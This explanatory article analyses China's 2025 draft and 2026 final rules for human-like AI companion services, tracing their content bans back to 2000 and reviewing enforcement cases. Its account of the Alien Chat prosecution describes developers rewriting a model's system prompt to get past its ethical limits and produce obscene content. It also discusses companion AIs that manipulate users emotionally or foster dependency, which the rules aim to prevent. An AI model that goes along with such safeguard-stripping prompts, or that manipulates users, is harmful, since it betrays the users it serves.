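# Prohibited content and emotional manipulation bans in China's draft rules for human-like AI

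## What the CAC published in December 2025

On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The best-known examples are companion apps, in which a user talks, often for months, with a virtual girlfriend, boyfriend or confidant. The Chinese name for these services is 拟人化互动服务, which translators translate as "human-like" or "anthropomorphic" interactive services.

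Article 7 of the draft lists things that nobody may do with a human-like AI service. Some of its bans protect the state and public order, and Chinese internet rules have contained versions of them since 2000. Others protect users from the service itself, for example by prohibiting false promises and emotional manipulation. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

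### The regulator and the legal weight of its rules

The CAC began in May 2011 as an office for policing online content. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, traces it to the Communist Party's propaganda system. Its first director also ran the Party's External Propaganda Office. In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a new Party group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping, and the State Council (China's cabinet) authorised it to manage online content and enforce the rules on it. Since 2018, the State Council has described it as one institution with two nameplates, one Party and one state, and has listed it directly under the Party's Central Committee. Three statutes, from 2016 and 2021, extended its reach to cybersecurity, data and personal information. The agency's first job was policing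 political content, which is probably part of why the list of bans in its draft rules for human-like AI opens with national security.

The draft's title describes it as "interim measures", which are a type of departmental rule. Ministries and similar bodies issue departmental rules in their own fields, and these rules are the lowest of the three main levels of national legislation. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), they rank below the State Council's administrative regulations, which rank below laws passed by the Congress or its Standing Committee. The Constitution ranks above all three.

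Because of its low rank, a departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without a basis in one of these, it may not reduce citizens' rights, add to their duties or expand the issuing department's powers. The State Council can change or annul a rule it finds inappropriate.

In Article 1 of the draft, the CAC cited five laws and three administrative regulations as its basis, among them the Civil Code, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. None of the eight is a statute on AI, because China had none. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei, two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote within days of publication that without an AI statute, the regulator had to borrow from other basic laws (贾 and 龙, 2025, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*).

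The CAC's authority to issue departmental rules is not entirely clear. It has issued them under its state name since 2017, but DigiChina pointed out in 2022 that this power belonged to State Council agencies and that the CAC did not formally seem to be one. The 2023 amendment of the Legislation Law partly addressed this by adding bodies "prescribed by law" to those that may make rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the amendment, cites as an example the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. The CAC looks like a similar case, though the commentary does not mention it.

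### From draft to force

The CAC published the rules as a draft for comment, which has no legal effect. The agency takes written opinions for a set period and then revises, adopts or drops the text. It invited comments on this draft by email or post until 25 January 2026 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). The comment period was thirty days, counting both end dates, which is usual for the CAC. The draft's last article left the month and day of entry into force blank.

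The CAC and four partner departments adopted the measures about eleven weeks after the comment period closed. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reported the release on 10 April. The partners were the Ministry of Public Security, the market regulator (the State Administration for Market Regulation), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission). The Legislation Law provides for joint rules where a matter falls within the powers of several departments. Providers had three months to prepare before the measures took effect on 15 July, a date Chen (2026) confirms in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*.

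### Which services the draft covers

Article 2 of the draft applies to products and services open to the public in mainland China that use AI to simulate human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles, and that interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other means. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), joins the simulation and emotional interaction conditions with "and/or", which suggests that either is enough. In the Chinese sentence both describe the same product, so the natural reading is that a service must meet both.

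Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, a newsletter article with an unofficial translation of the draft rules, places virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, digital humans and voice companions within their scope. Speech-to-text tools and image generators fall outside it because they do not imitate a person. A company's in-house systems and products for users overseas are also excluded.

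The hard cases depend on the phrase "emotional interaction", which the CAC left undefined. A virtual pet might count if it keeps up an emotional exchange, but perhaps not if it only responds to being fed. Geopolitechs would judge a language tutor with a name and a cheerful manner by the purpose of the exchange, the intent behind the design and the depth of the relationship. General-purpose chatbots are the most important borderline case, because so many people use them and some users confide in them even when they are sold as work tools. 贾 and 龙 found no clear answer in the text on whether it covers a service that only answers factual questions.

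Two legal scholars at Xiamen University, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, have proposed a way to draw the line. The problem outlived the draft, and their article, 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, addresses the final measures. They separate functional interaction, where a person wants a task done, from emotional interaction, where the relationship is the point. Their test has four signs:

- the exchange continues over many turns;
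- the system adapts to one particular user;
- its responses go beyond the task into comfort or companionship;
- its main purpose is something like a human relationship.

A service does not need to show all four. This approach would cover AI pets, virtual idols that bond with their fans, and non-medical emotional counselling. It would exclude game characters that talk only about the game, government help desks, and software that explains school lessons. The final measures moved partway in this direction by requiring *continuing* emotional interaction and naming some exclusions, such as customer service and work assistants.

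Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules cover foreign companies. 贾 and 龙 thought Article 2's wording could cover a service offered from abroad to people in China. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers this unlikely for the final measures, which use much the same wording about the Chinese public. The firm reasons that China's 2023 rules on generative AI expressly mention foreign providers, while the final measures do not, which is a fair argument but not conclusive.

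Most of the draft's duties fall on the provider, which Article 30 defines as any organisation or individual that uses AI technology to provide a human-like AI service. The definition doesn't make clear whether a company that only supplies the model behind someone else's companion app is also a provider, and 董 and 汪 criticise this gap.

Most of the other articles cover what a provider must build. Providers must show users that they are talking to an AI, prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave when they ask to. A human operator must take over the conversation when a user explicitly raises suicide or self-harm. Providers must offer a separate mode for minors and get a guardian's consent before providing them with emotional companionship. They may not simulate an elderly user's relatives.

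A provider must also carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office when it launches the service, makes a major technical change, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment exists.

### The eight items of Article 7

Article 7 opens with a general duty to obey laws and administrative regulations and to respect social morality and ethics, followed by eight numbered items. The CAC did not sort the items into categories, so the labels in the right-hand column of this table are analytical and do not come from the draft's wording.

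| Item | What it bans | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content that endangers national security, national honour or ethnic unity, involves illegal religious activity, or spreads disruptive rumours | State and public order |
| 2 | Content that promotes obscenity, gambling or violence, or incites crime | State and public order |
| 3 | Content that insults or defames others and infringes their rights | State and public order |
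| 4 | False promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, and services that damage social relationships | User protection |
| 5 | Encouraging or glorifying suicide or self-harm, and harming users by verbal abuse or emotional manipulation | User protection |
| 6 | Inducing unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps | User protection |
| 7 | Inducing or extracting classified or sensitive information | Both |
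| 8 | Anything else that breaks laws, administrative regulations or state provisions | Catch-all |

The labels fit some items better than others. Defamation, in item 3, injures a particular person, but the ban on it belongs with older limits on what people may publish. Item 7 protects both the state, whose secrets a chatbot might coax out of an official, and users, who might be coaxed into revealing private details.

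The article covers both "providing and using" a human-like interactive service, so it binds users as well as companies. According to Xinhua's official English summary, *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services* (2025), neither providers nor users may generate or spread banned content. A user could easily break items 1 to 3, for example by getting a companion to write a defamatory post and then sharing it. It is harder to see how an ordinary user would break items 4 to 6, which describe what a service does to its user. Mayer Brown reads the article in roughly this way, with the content bans applying to everyone and the ban on false promises applying to providers.

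The penalty clause, Article 29, covers only providers, who would be penalised under existing laws and regulations. Where those set no penalty, the authorities could issue a warning or public criticism and order a correction. They could also suspend the service if the provider refused or the case was serious. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft had no fines of its own. A user who broke Article 7 could have been penalised only under some other law. In the final measures, the list of prohibitions applies only to providers.

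### Core socialist values

Foreign news reports and law-firm summaries also picked up the draft's mention of "core socialist values". This is the Communist Party's official list of twelve:

- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony;
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law;
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

The Party announced the core socialist values at its Eighteenth Congress in November 2012 and then worked them into legislation. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 committed the state to spreading them online. In 2018 an amendment added them to Article 24 of the Constitution, and that year the Party issued a plan for incorporating them throughout the country's laws. Article 1 of the Civil Code of 2020 includes them among the code's purposes. Since 2023 the Legislation Law has required legislation to "advocate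 and promote" them.

CAC rules followed the pattern. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), a translation of an earlier CAC draft on AI-generated and AI-altered media, lists the values in Article 1 as one of the reasons for the rules.

The December 2025 draft made less of them than readers of the news would have gathered. Scientific American reported that human-like AI systems would need to "espouse" the values. A Bloomberg story, which ran as Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025), had the systems "acting with" them, and the law firm Baker Botts told clients that all AI-generated content would have to conform to them. No clause of the draft contains such a requirement. The values appear in two places:

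- Article 6 encourages providers to expand into fields such as cultural communication and companionship for the elderly, and to build an "application ecosystem" consistent with the values. This is an encouragement, with no duty attached.
- Article 10 requires providers to train their models on datasets that are consistent with the values and reflect traditional Chinese culture. This is a duty, but it concerns what goes into the model. Geopolitechs expected companies to have great trouble turning it into concrete compliance steps.

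Neither article requires an AI girlfriend to promote patriotism, and Article 7, where one would expect a rule on what the chatbot may say, does not mention the values.

Still, the summaries were less wrong about Chinese law than about the draft. The 2023 measures on generative AI already require providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, and they also apply to companion apps that run on generative models. In April 2026, the CAC and its partners added content that violates these values to the list of banned content, which brought the final measures much closer to what the press had reported in December.

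## Where the list of banned content came from, 2000 to 2023

Any Chinese internet company would have recognized the first three items of draft Article 7. Most of their wording comes from a list that the State Council adopted in September 2000 with websites in mind. Regulators repeated or referred to the list each time they wrote rules for a newer technology.

### The list of 2000

The list of banned content comes from Article 15 of the State Council's *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000). The measures required commercial sites to hold a licence and free ones to register, and Article 15 banned nine kinds of content on both. The table puts these beside the draft, in Geopolitechs' English translation, slightly shortened.

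| 2000 Measures, Article 15 | Draft, Article 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opposing the basic principles of the Constitution | No equivalent | Dropped |
| 2. Endangering national security, divulging state secrets, subverting state power, destroying national unity | Endangering national security (item 1) | Shortened |
| 3. Harming national honour and interests | Harming national honour and interests (item 1) | Copied |
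| 4. Inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination, destroying ethnic unity | Undermining ethnic unity (item 1) | Shortened |
| 5. Undermining state religious policy, propagating heresy and feudal superstition | Conducting illegal religious activities (item 1) | Replaced |
| 6. Spreading rumours, disturbing social order, destroying social stability | Spreading rumours to disrupt economic and social order (item 1) | Reworded |
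| 7. Obscenity, pornography, gambling, violence, murder, terror, instigating crime | Obscenity, gambling, violence, inciting crime (item 2) | Shortened |
| 8. Insulting or slandering others, harming their lawful rights and interests | Insulting or defaming others, infringing their lawful rights and interests (item 3) | Copied |
| 9. Other content that laws or administrative regulations prohibit | Other violations of laws, administrative regulations and state provisions (item 8) | Widened |

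The omissions matter less than they seem to. Subverting the state endangers national security on any reading, and item 1 of the draft ends with "etc.", so its examples are not exhaustive. State secrets reappear in item 7, which prohibits a service from coaxing them out of someone, whereas the 2000 Measures prohibit publishing them. 贾 and 龙 summarised item 2 with the stock phrase 黄、赌、毒 ("pornography, gambling and drugs"), although the item does not mention drugs. This small slip suggests that Chinese lawyers saw this part of the article as routine.

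Article 15 binds internet information service providers, which the measures define as those who provide information to users over the internet. It does not name users, but Article 20 exposes anyone who produces or spreads the listed content, including individuals who post it, to criminal or police penalties.

Providers had fairly modest duties over other people's content. Under Article 16, a provider that discovered content on its site "clearly" belonging to one of the nine kinds had to stop transmitting it, keep the records and report it to the authorities. The measures made providers answerable for the lawfulness of the information they supplied, but did not expressly require them to search for violations.

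Later rules kept the routine of stopping, recording and reporting, and the draft applies it to users as well. Under draft Article 23, a provider that discovers a major safety risk involving a user must restrict or suspend that user's service, preserve the records and report to the authorities.

The State Council reused the list almost immediately. China Daily's *Regulations on Administration of Business Premises for Internet Access Services* (2015), an English text of the rules for internet cafés, has much the same prohibitions in much the same order, and adds only a ban on content that harms social ethics or "excellent national cultural traditions". Drafters routinely repeated the list in each new set of rules long before anyone applied it to AI.

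The 2000 Measures outrank the CAC's own rules because they are an administrative regulation. The State Council revised them in 2011, and the CAC lists them in Article 1 as one of the draft's legal bases.

### Illegal content and "bad" content, 2019

The CAC issued its own, longer version of the list in December 2019, in provisions on the "ecological governance" of online content that took effect on 1 March 2020. Article 6 lists eleven kinds of illegal information, two of which were new. One is content that distorts or defames the deeds of heroes and martyrs, and the other is content that promotes terrorism or extremism. The December 2025 draft does not include either of these two categories.

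The draft did adopt a smaller change from 2019. The 2000 list banned rumours that disturb social order. In AppInChina's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, an English translation of the 2019 text, the item covers "spreading rumors and disturbing the economic and social order". A false report of a bank run would fit the newer wording more easily. The draft also mentions economic order, so here the CAC followed its own 2019 text rather than the State Council's 2000 list. The 2019 provisions on insult and defamation name reputation and privacy among the rights at stake, but the draft returned to the general phrase of 2000.

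The larger innovation was a second category, in Article 7 of the provisions, for information that is "bad" (不良) without being illegal. It has nine kinds:

- headlines that exaggerate and do not match the content;
- hyped gossip and scandal;
- improper comment on disasters;
- sexual innuendo;
- gore and cruelty that cause physical or mental discomfort;
- incitement of discrimination between groups or regions;
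- vulgar content;
- content that may lead minors to copy unsafe behaviour or pick up bad habits;
- anything else that harms the online environment.

Nobody may make, copy or publish illegal information. Producers must take measures to "prevent and resist" bad information, and platforms may not show it in prominent places such as the first screen of a home page, a pop-up window or a list of trending searches. A platform that discovers either kind must act on it and report it. Article 5 adds a third category for content that the CAC encourages, including Party policy and the core socialist values.

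The restrictions on some "bad" kinds of content come close to user protection, especially those on distressing images and on dangerous behaviour that minors might copy. In 2019 the CAC wanted companies to curb such material and keep it off their front pages. Draft Article 7 has no such middle category, and puts glorifying suicide under the same "shall not" as endangering national security.

The provisions apply to content producers, the platforms that carry the content, and platform users. Users may not publish illegal information in posts, replies, messages or the comments that scroll across videos. Article 23 also bars all three groups from using deep learning, virtual reality and other new technologies for activities prohibited by laws and administrative regulations.

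Even so, these rules were written for people posting to other people. They fit a companion chatbot awkwardly because its messages go privately to one user and no person writes them. The company behind the chatbot could arguably count as a "producer", which Article 41 defines as any organisation or individual that makes, copies or publishes online content, but later rules removed the need for that argument.

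### The ban on addictive algorithms, 2022

Next, on 31 December 2021, the CAC and three other departments issued provisions on algorithmic recommendation, the software that selects what people see. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. Despite their name, they cover much more than recommendation feeds. Article 2 lists five types of algorithm that provide information to users, the first of which is the "generative or synthetic" type.

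In Article 6, the CAC shortened the content ban instead of repeating the full list. The article binds only providers, who may not use their services to spread information that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, or to engage in prohibited activities such as harming national security, disrupting the economic and social order, and infringing other people's rights. They must also prevent and curb the spread of "bad" information, the category from 2019.

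Article 8 is a different kind of rule. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, render it as a ban on algorithmic models that violate laws or ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". Addiction and overspending are therefore only examples, and a model could presumably break the article in other ways.

Article 8 applies this ban to the model rather than to individual pieces of content, because inspecting them one by one would not reveal whether a feed is addictive. A moderator can look at a post and decide whether it is obscene, but a video feed can keep people watching until three in the morning even if every clip in it is harmless. Article 8 also requires providers to regularly examine, assess and verify their algorithms' mechanisms, models, data and results. The results matter most here, because addiction would show up in them, for instance in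 session lengths or spending records. The provisions do not define addiction or excessive consumption, and they set no threshold for either.

The August 2021 draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), banned models that lead users to addiction or "high-value consumption" and so offend public order and good customs. The final text changed "high-value" to "excessive". "High-value" refers to the amount spent, while "excessive" suggests spending more than the user can afford or meant to spend. That is probably closer to the harm, but it is harder to measure.

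The CAC set a fine for breaking this rule in the provisions themselves. A provider that breaks Article 8 and refuses to correct the problem, or whose case is serious, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, unless a higher law already sets a penalty. The 2021 draft had proposed 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. For a breach of the content ban in Article 6, the provisions only refer the authorities to other laws and rules.

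The CAC put the general ban on addictive models in the chapter on "information service norms", along with the content ban and the duty to spread "positive energy". The provisions have a separate chapter on protecting users' rights, with articles on minors, the elderly, workers and consumers, but it contains only a narrower version of the ban, for children. Article 18 prohibits providers from using algorithms to lead minors into online addiction, and from pushing them content that may prompt unsafe imitation or bad habits. Part of that wording comes from the 2019 category of bad information, which becomes a prohibition when the audience is minors.

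The CAC returned to the subject in November 2024 with a campaign on recommendation algorithms. *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms* (Li, 2024) reported that the campaign was meant to stop "information cocoons" from forming and to protect vulnerable users such as children and the elderly.

The 2022 ban on addictive models very probably already applied to AI companions, since a companion app generates text for its users with an algorithm, which is what Article 2 describes. The CAC evidently thought so, because Article 25 of the December 2025 draft requires providers of human-like services to register their algorithms under the 2022 provisions. 贾 and 龙 pointed out that the 2022 provisions require registration only from services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a condition the draft does not repeat. They advised meeting each set of duties separately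 where the two overlap. The ban itself has no such condition, so the uncertainty about registration does not affect it.

An app designed to keep lonely users talking and paying was therefore at legal risk from March 2022. The 2022 provisions covered how long users stayed and how much they spent, but had nothing specific on the feelings that kept them there. They did not mention emotional manipulation, false promises or damaged relationships.

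### Chatbots come under the content rules, 2023

In November 2022, the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued provisions on "deep synthesis", the CAC's term for technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality and similar methods to generate or alter text, sound, images and video. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. They most obviously targeted deepfakes, but they also covered chatbots from the start because the definition in Article 23 includes question-and-answer dialogue.

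Article 6 again refers to information prohibited by laws and administrative regulations without listing it. Under the article, "no organisation or individual" may use a deep synthesis service to make, copy, publish or spread such information. The 2019 provisions had forbidden users to publish illegal content, but now a user could break the rules by getting a chatbot to write it, even without showing it to anyone. The article also bans harming the country's image and forbids providers and users to make or spread fake news.

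Providers' duties also grew. In 2000, a provider's express duty began when it came across a banned page. By 2023, Article 10 required providers to review both what users type in and what the system produces, by technical or human means. For a companion app, that means checking what a user confides as well as what the companion replies. Providers must also keep logs and maintain a database of features for recognising illegal and bad information. When they find a violation, they have to report it and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

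Article 17 is the earliest of these rules to cover software that passes for a person. It requires a conspicuous label on several kinds of output that might confuse or mislead the public, including "intelligent dialogue" and other services that simulate a natural person in text. The draft's requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI follows from the same concern.

The provisions also distinguish the provider of a service from its "technical supporter", the company that supplies the underlying technology, and give the supporter its own duties, such as managing training data. The CAC did not include this distinction in the December 2025 draft, which helps explain why the draft's definition of a provider left the position of model suppliers unclear.

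Seven months later, on 10 July 2023, the CAC and six other departments issued the rules that matter most for companion chatbots, the interim measures on generative AI. They took effect on 15 August and apply to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. The measures clearly cover a virtual girlfriend whose replies come from a language model, whether or not the exchange counts as "emotional".

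The key provision, Article 4, opens with a general duty to obey laws and administrative regulations and to respect social morality and ethics when providing and using generative AI. Draft Article 7 begins almost identically. Latham & Watkins similarly observed that the final measures' emphasis on social morality and ethics also appears in other Chinese AI rules. The CAC therefore seems to have taken the opening of Article 7 from the 2023 rules and most of the bans that follow it from the 2000 rules.

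Item 1 of Article 4 then requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values. In the same sentence it forbids them to generate content that:

- incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- endangers national security and interests or harms the country's image;
- incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability;
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
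- is violent, obscene, or false and harmful.

The list ends with a reference to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, which brings in the 2000 Measures.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises the duty as a mandate that AI-generated content "adhere to" the values. That fairly describes its effect, but the duty falls on the people who provide and use the service, which makes some difference to what a company must do. The measures do not define "uphold", and they do not require each answer to express one of the twelve values. Providers can turn the list of prohibited content into tests and filters, so the list probably has most of the practical effect. The general duty still matters for content the list does not cover. If an AI companion kept mocking patriotism without inciting anything, its provider would have trouble arguing that the service upheld the values.

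This duty had applied to companion chatbots for more than two years when the CAC published the draft.

Article 4 also contains an early form of user protection. In Digital Watch's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, item 4 requires providers and users to "not endanger the physical and mental health of others". For a provider, "others" naturally includes the people who use its product. The clause does not explain how a chatbot might cause such harm. Item 5 of the draft also covers bodily and mental health, but it names the methods of harm: encouraging suicide or self-harm, verbal abuse and emotional manipulation.

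Earlier rules had already placed the two kinds of ban closer and closer together. In 2022 the CAC put them in separate articles of one chapter. In 2023 they were separate items in one article, with items on discrimination, intellectual property and competition between them. Like the 2023 article, the draft listed both kinds together, but in more detail.

### What deleting the three items would have changed

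Suppose the CAC had removed items 1 to 3 from the draft and kept the rest, and an AI companion then wrote an obscene story at a user's request. The provider would still violate the 2000 Measures, which prohibit producing obscene content, and both provider and user would violate the 2023 measures on generative AI. The deep synthesis provisions would still require the provider to screen the request and the reply. The story would also violate the draft itself, because item 8 covers anything else that breaks laws, administrative regulations or state provisions.

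Earlier rules also banned content that endangers national security, stirs up ethnic hatred or defames someone. Those rules did not depend on the draft, and the CAC could not have repealed the State Council's list by leaving it out of a departmental rule. Leaving it out would not have changed penalties much either, since under Article 29 of the draft the authorities turn to existing laws first. The security assessment would not have become noticeably lighter, because draft Article 22 requires providers to concentrate on how they carry out Articles 8 to 20, which does not include Article 7.

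The clearest loss would have been the phrase "illegal religious activities", which does not appear in the older lists but has a counterpart in the National Religious Affairs Administration's *Measures on Internet Religious Information Services*. The measures require a licence to offer religious doctrine, knowledge or culture to the public through websites, apps, messaging and similar channels, and one of their stated principles is to stop illegal activity. If a companion app had preached without a licence, those rules would probably have applied first.

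Items 4 to 6 had less precedent. Without them, users would have had the 2022 ban on addictive algorithms, the 2023 clause on physical and mental health, and whatever protection they could draw from general laws such as the Civil Code. None of the earlier CAC rules prohibited a service from making false promises that seriously affect a user's behaviour, or from damaging the user's relationships with other people. Items 4 to 6 also have a weaker legal basis. A departmental rule needs a basis in higher law, and for items 1 to 3 the CAC could rely on a State Council regulation with nearly the same wording. It had no such text for emotional manipulation.

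## How AI companions became a concern for Chinese regulators, 2023 to 2025

The CAC had few Chinese cases of emotional harm to draw on when it wrote items 4 to 6. Between 2023 and 2025 the authorities acted against several companion apps, but reportedly for sexual content, which the State Council's list had covered since 2000. Concern about emotional harm came mainly from lawsuits and regulatory action abroad, and from signs that many young people in China were growing attached to chatbots.

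### The growth of companion apps

Glow, an early Chinese companion app, let users create characters and talk to them. Its developer, MiniMax, removed it from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Glow's product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions. The figure comes from one employee, but it helps explain why the authorities first treated these apps as a pornography problem.

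Chinese AI social apps had 71.9 million monthly active users by August 2025, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile cited in Caixin's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025). AI search engines and assistants had more than 650 million. The two leading social apps, MiniMax's Xingye and ByteDance's BagelBell, each lost more than 12% of their monthly users in the year to June. Both are role-play apps where users design characters and act out stories with them. Other apps offer partners modelled on celebrities or ideal lovers, an idea borrowed from romance games.

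The CAC published its draft when the best-known apps were shrinking. Caixin partly blamed chatbots that forgot earlier conversations or mixed up details, which spoiled the illusion of a companion. Many users were young and had little to spend. The weak market did not make emotional manipulation less likely, because an app that depends on subscriptions and loses users quickly has a strong commercial reason to deepen their attachment.

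The 71.9 million figure probably leaves out people who built a companion inside a general assistant. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, allowed this until July 2026 and had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*. Nobody seems to have published how many of them used it for companionship.

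Estimates of the money involved vary widely. Just Security cites a Chinese industry estimate of 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) for the "intelligent companion" market in 2025. Consumers worldwide had spent only $221 million on AI companion apps by July 2025, according to figures that the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan cites in 辛 (2026), *价值嵌入与程序防御*. The Chinese estimate must include much more than app subscriptions, perhaps toys and other devices.

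### The Zhumengdao summons

On 19 June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao (筑梦岛), a popular companion app. MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025), which calls the app "Dreamland AI", says the reason was vulgar and inappropriate content. The regulator ordered the operator to correct its moderation failures immediately and to supervise AI-generated conversations more closely. Sixth Tone adds that the content was suggestive and harmed minors. Neither report mentions a fine, or a complaint that the app had manipulated users or made them dependent.

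The summons came during a national campaign against AI misuse, which had begun in April. A week before the summons, TechNode (2025) reported that Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 AI agents. The violations it listed included tools that undress people in photographs, cloning of faces and voices without permission, and unregistered AI services. The day after the summons, the CAC announced that the next phase would focus on AI-generated rumours and vulgar content (The Star, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). Caixin also lists preventing addiction among minors as an aim of the campaign, which seems to be the closest the campaign came to addressing emotional harm.

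Guangdong's regulator took similar action that spring, removing an AI app that had produced indecent text and audio and warning its operator. According to MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025), inspectors found the app's review mechanism inadequate, and the regulator relied on the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI. It therefore already had the powers it needed to act against obscene chatbots.

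### The Alien Chat convictions

The most serious Chinese case concerned Alien Chat, an app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Its developers connected it to a language model from outside China and launched it in June 2023. Police arrested two of the developers in April 2024 after a user reported the app, and the service stopped.

In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of making obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other eighteen months. In a final ruling on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to "making and disseminating" obscene material for profit but upheld the sentences.

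扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026) gives the trial court's findings. The app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 had paid 3.63 million yuan, or about 150 yuan each. The police randomly sampled 150 paying users and examined 12,495 of their chats. They classed 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene, and these involved 141 of the 150 users. The sample covered only paying users, so it reveals little about the other 92,000.

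The trial court's reasoning depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything. The court found that the developers had written and rewritten this prompt to get around the model's ethical limits, which allowed the model to produce obscene content continuously. On that view, the developers had made the material, even though the model composed every sentence and the users started the conversations.

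The defence disputed intent and harm. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, argued in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) that the client had edited the prompt to make the model cleverer and more responsive to users' emotional needs. Zhou also said that foreign models at the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway. But the first argument is hard to accept because the prompt included an instruction to expect explicit sexual content.

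Zhou's stronger argument, about harm, is that each chat was between one user and a machine, nobody else saw it, and the user had steered it toward sexual content. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, added that the developers had at most helped users to generate pornography, and questioned punishing them when nobody had charged the users. An unnamed Chinese analyst answered that even private chats can disrupt social order if a company designs its model to supply explicit content to anyone who signs up.

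The authorities themselves had trouble deciding what the crime was. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces how the offence changed for one of the two defendants:

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain the defendant | Making obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Making and disseminating obscene material for profit; illegal use of an information network |
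| Police send the case to prosecutors | Making obscene material for profit; illegal use of an information network |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| Trial court convicts | Making obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court rules | Making and disseminating obscene material for profit |

Under "making", the developer counts as the author of what the chatbot writes, and under "disseminating", as its distributor. The CAC's 2019 content rules had similarly left unclear whether the company behind a chatbot counts as a "producer" of its messages. The appeal court held the developers responsible on both grounds. By then, a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, had convicted six developers of an erotic chatbot for making obscene material, on much the same reasoning about system prompts, as 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reported.

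The arrests affected the industry well before the verdict. The South China Morning Post reported that some developers lengthened their lists of sensitive words and invited users to test their filters against pornography and violence. Caixin found that companion apps were checking both users' messages and the model's replies, and that a few had added calming features for users who expressed distress. The state-run China Daily quoted experts who warned developers not to cross legal, ethical and safety boundaries to gain users.

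Alien Chat sold emotional companionship, and its developers went to prison over the app's sexual content. Reports of the case do not suggest that the court considered whether the app had made anyone dependent, isolated or worse off.

### The 2025 survey of minors

The most widely quoted Chinese evidence on attachment to AI is a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI, and more than 20% said they "did not want to talk with real people" and only wanted to chat with AI.

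If a fifth of Chinese children really preferred chatbots to people, that would be alarming. But the published accounts leave a lot open:

- **Wording.** Xinhua presents the answer as something the children said about themselves. Just Security describes a preference for chatting only with AI, and adds that more than 20% tended to rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves. Neither gives the question or the possible answers. A child who agrees that they have sometimes felt this way is very different from one who always does.
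- **Who answered.** If the researchers put the question only to children who had used AI, 20% of them would be about 12% of the whole sample.
- **Where.** Xinhua describes a survey across the country, while Just Security mentions seven provinces. Neither explains how the researchers chose the children.
- **What counts as AI.** The 60% presumably includes children who used it only for homework, so it is no guide to the popularity of companion apps.

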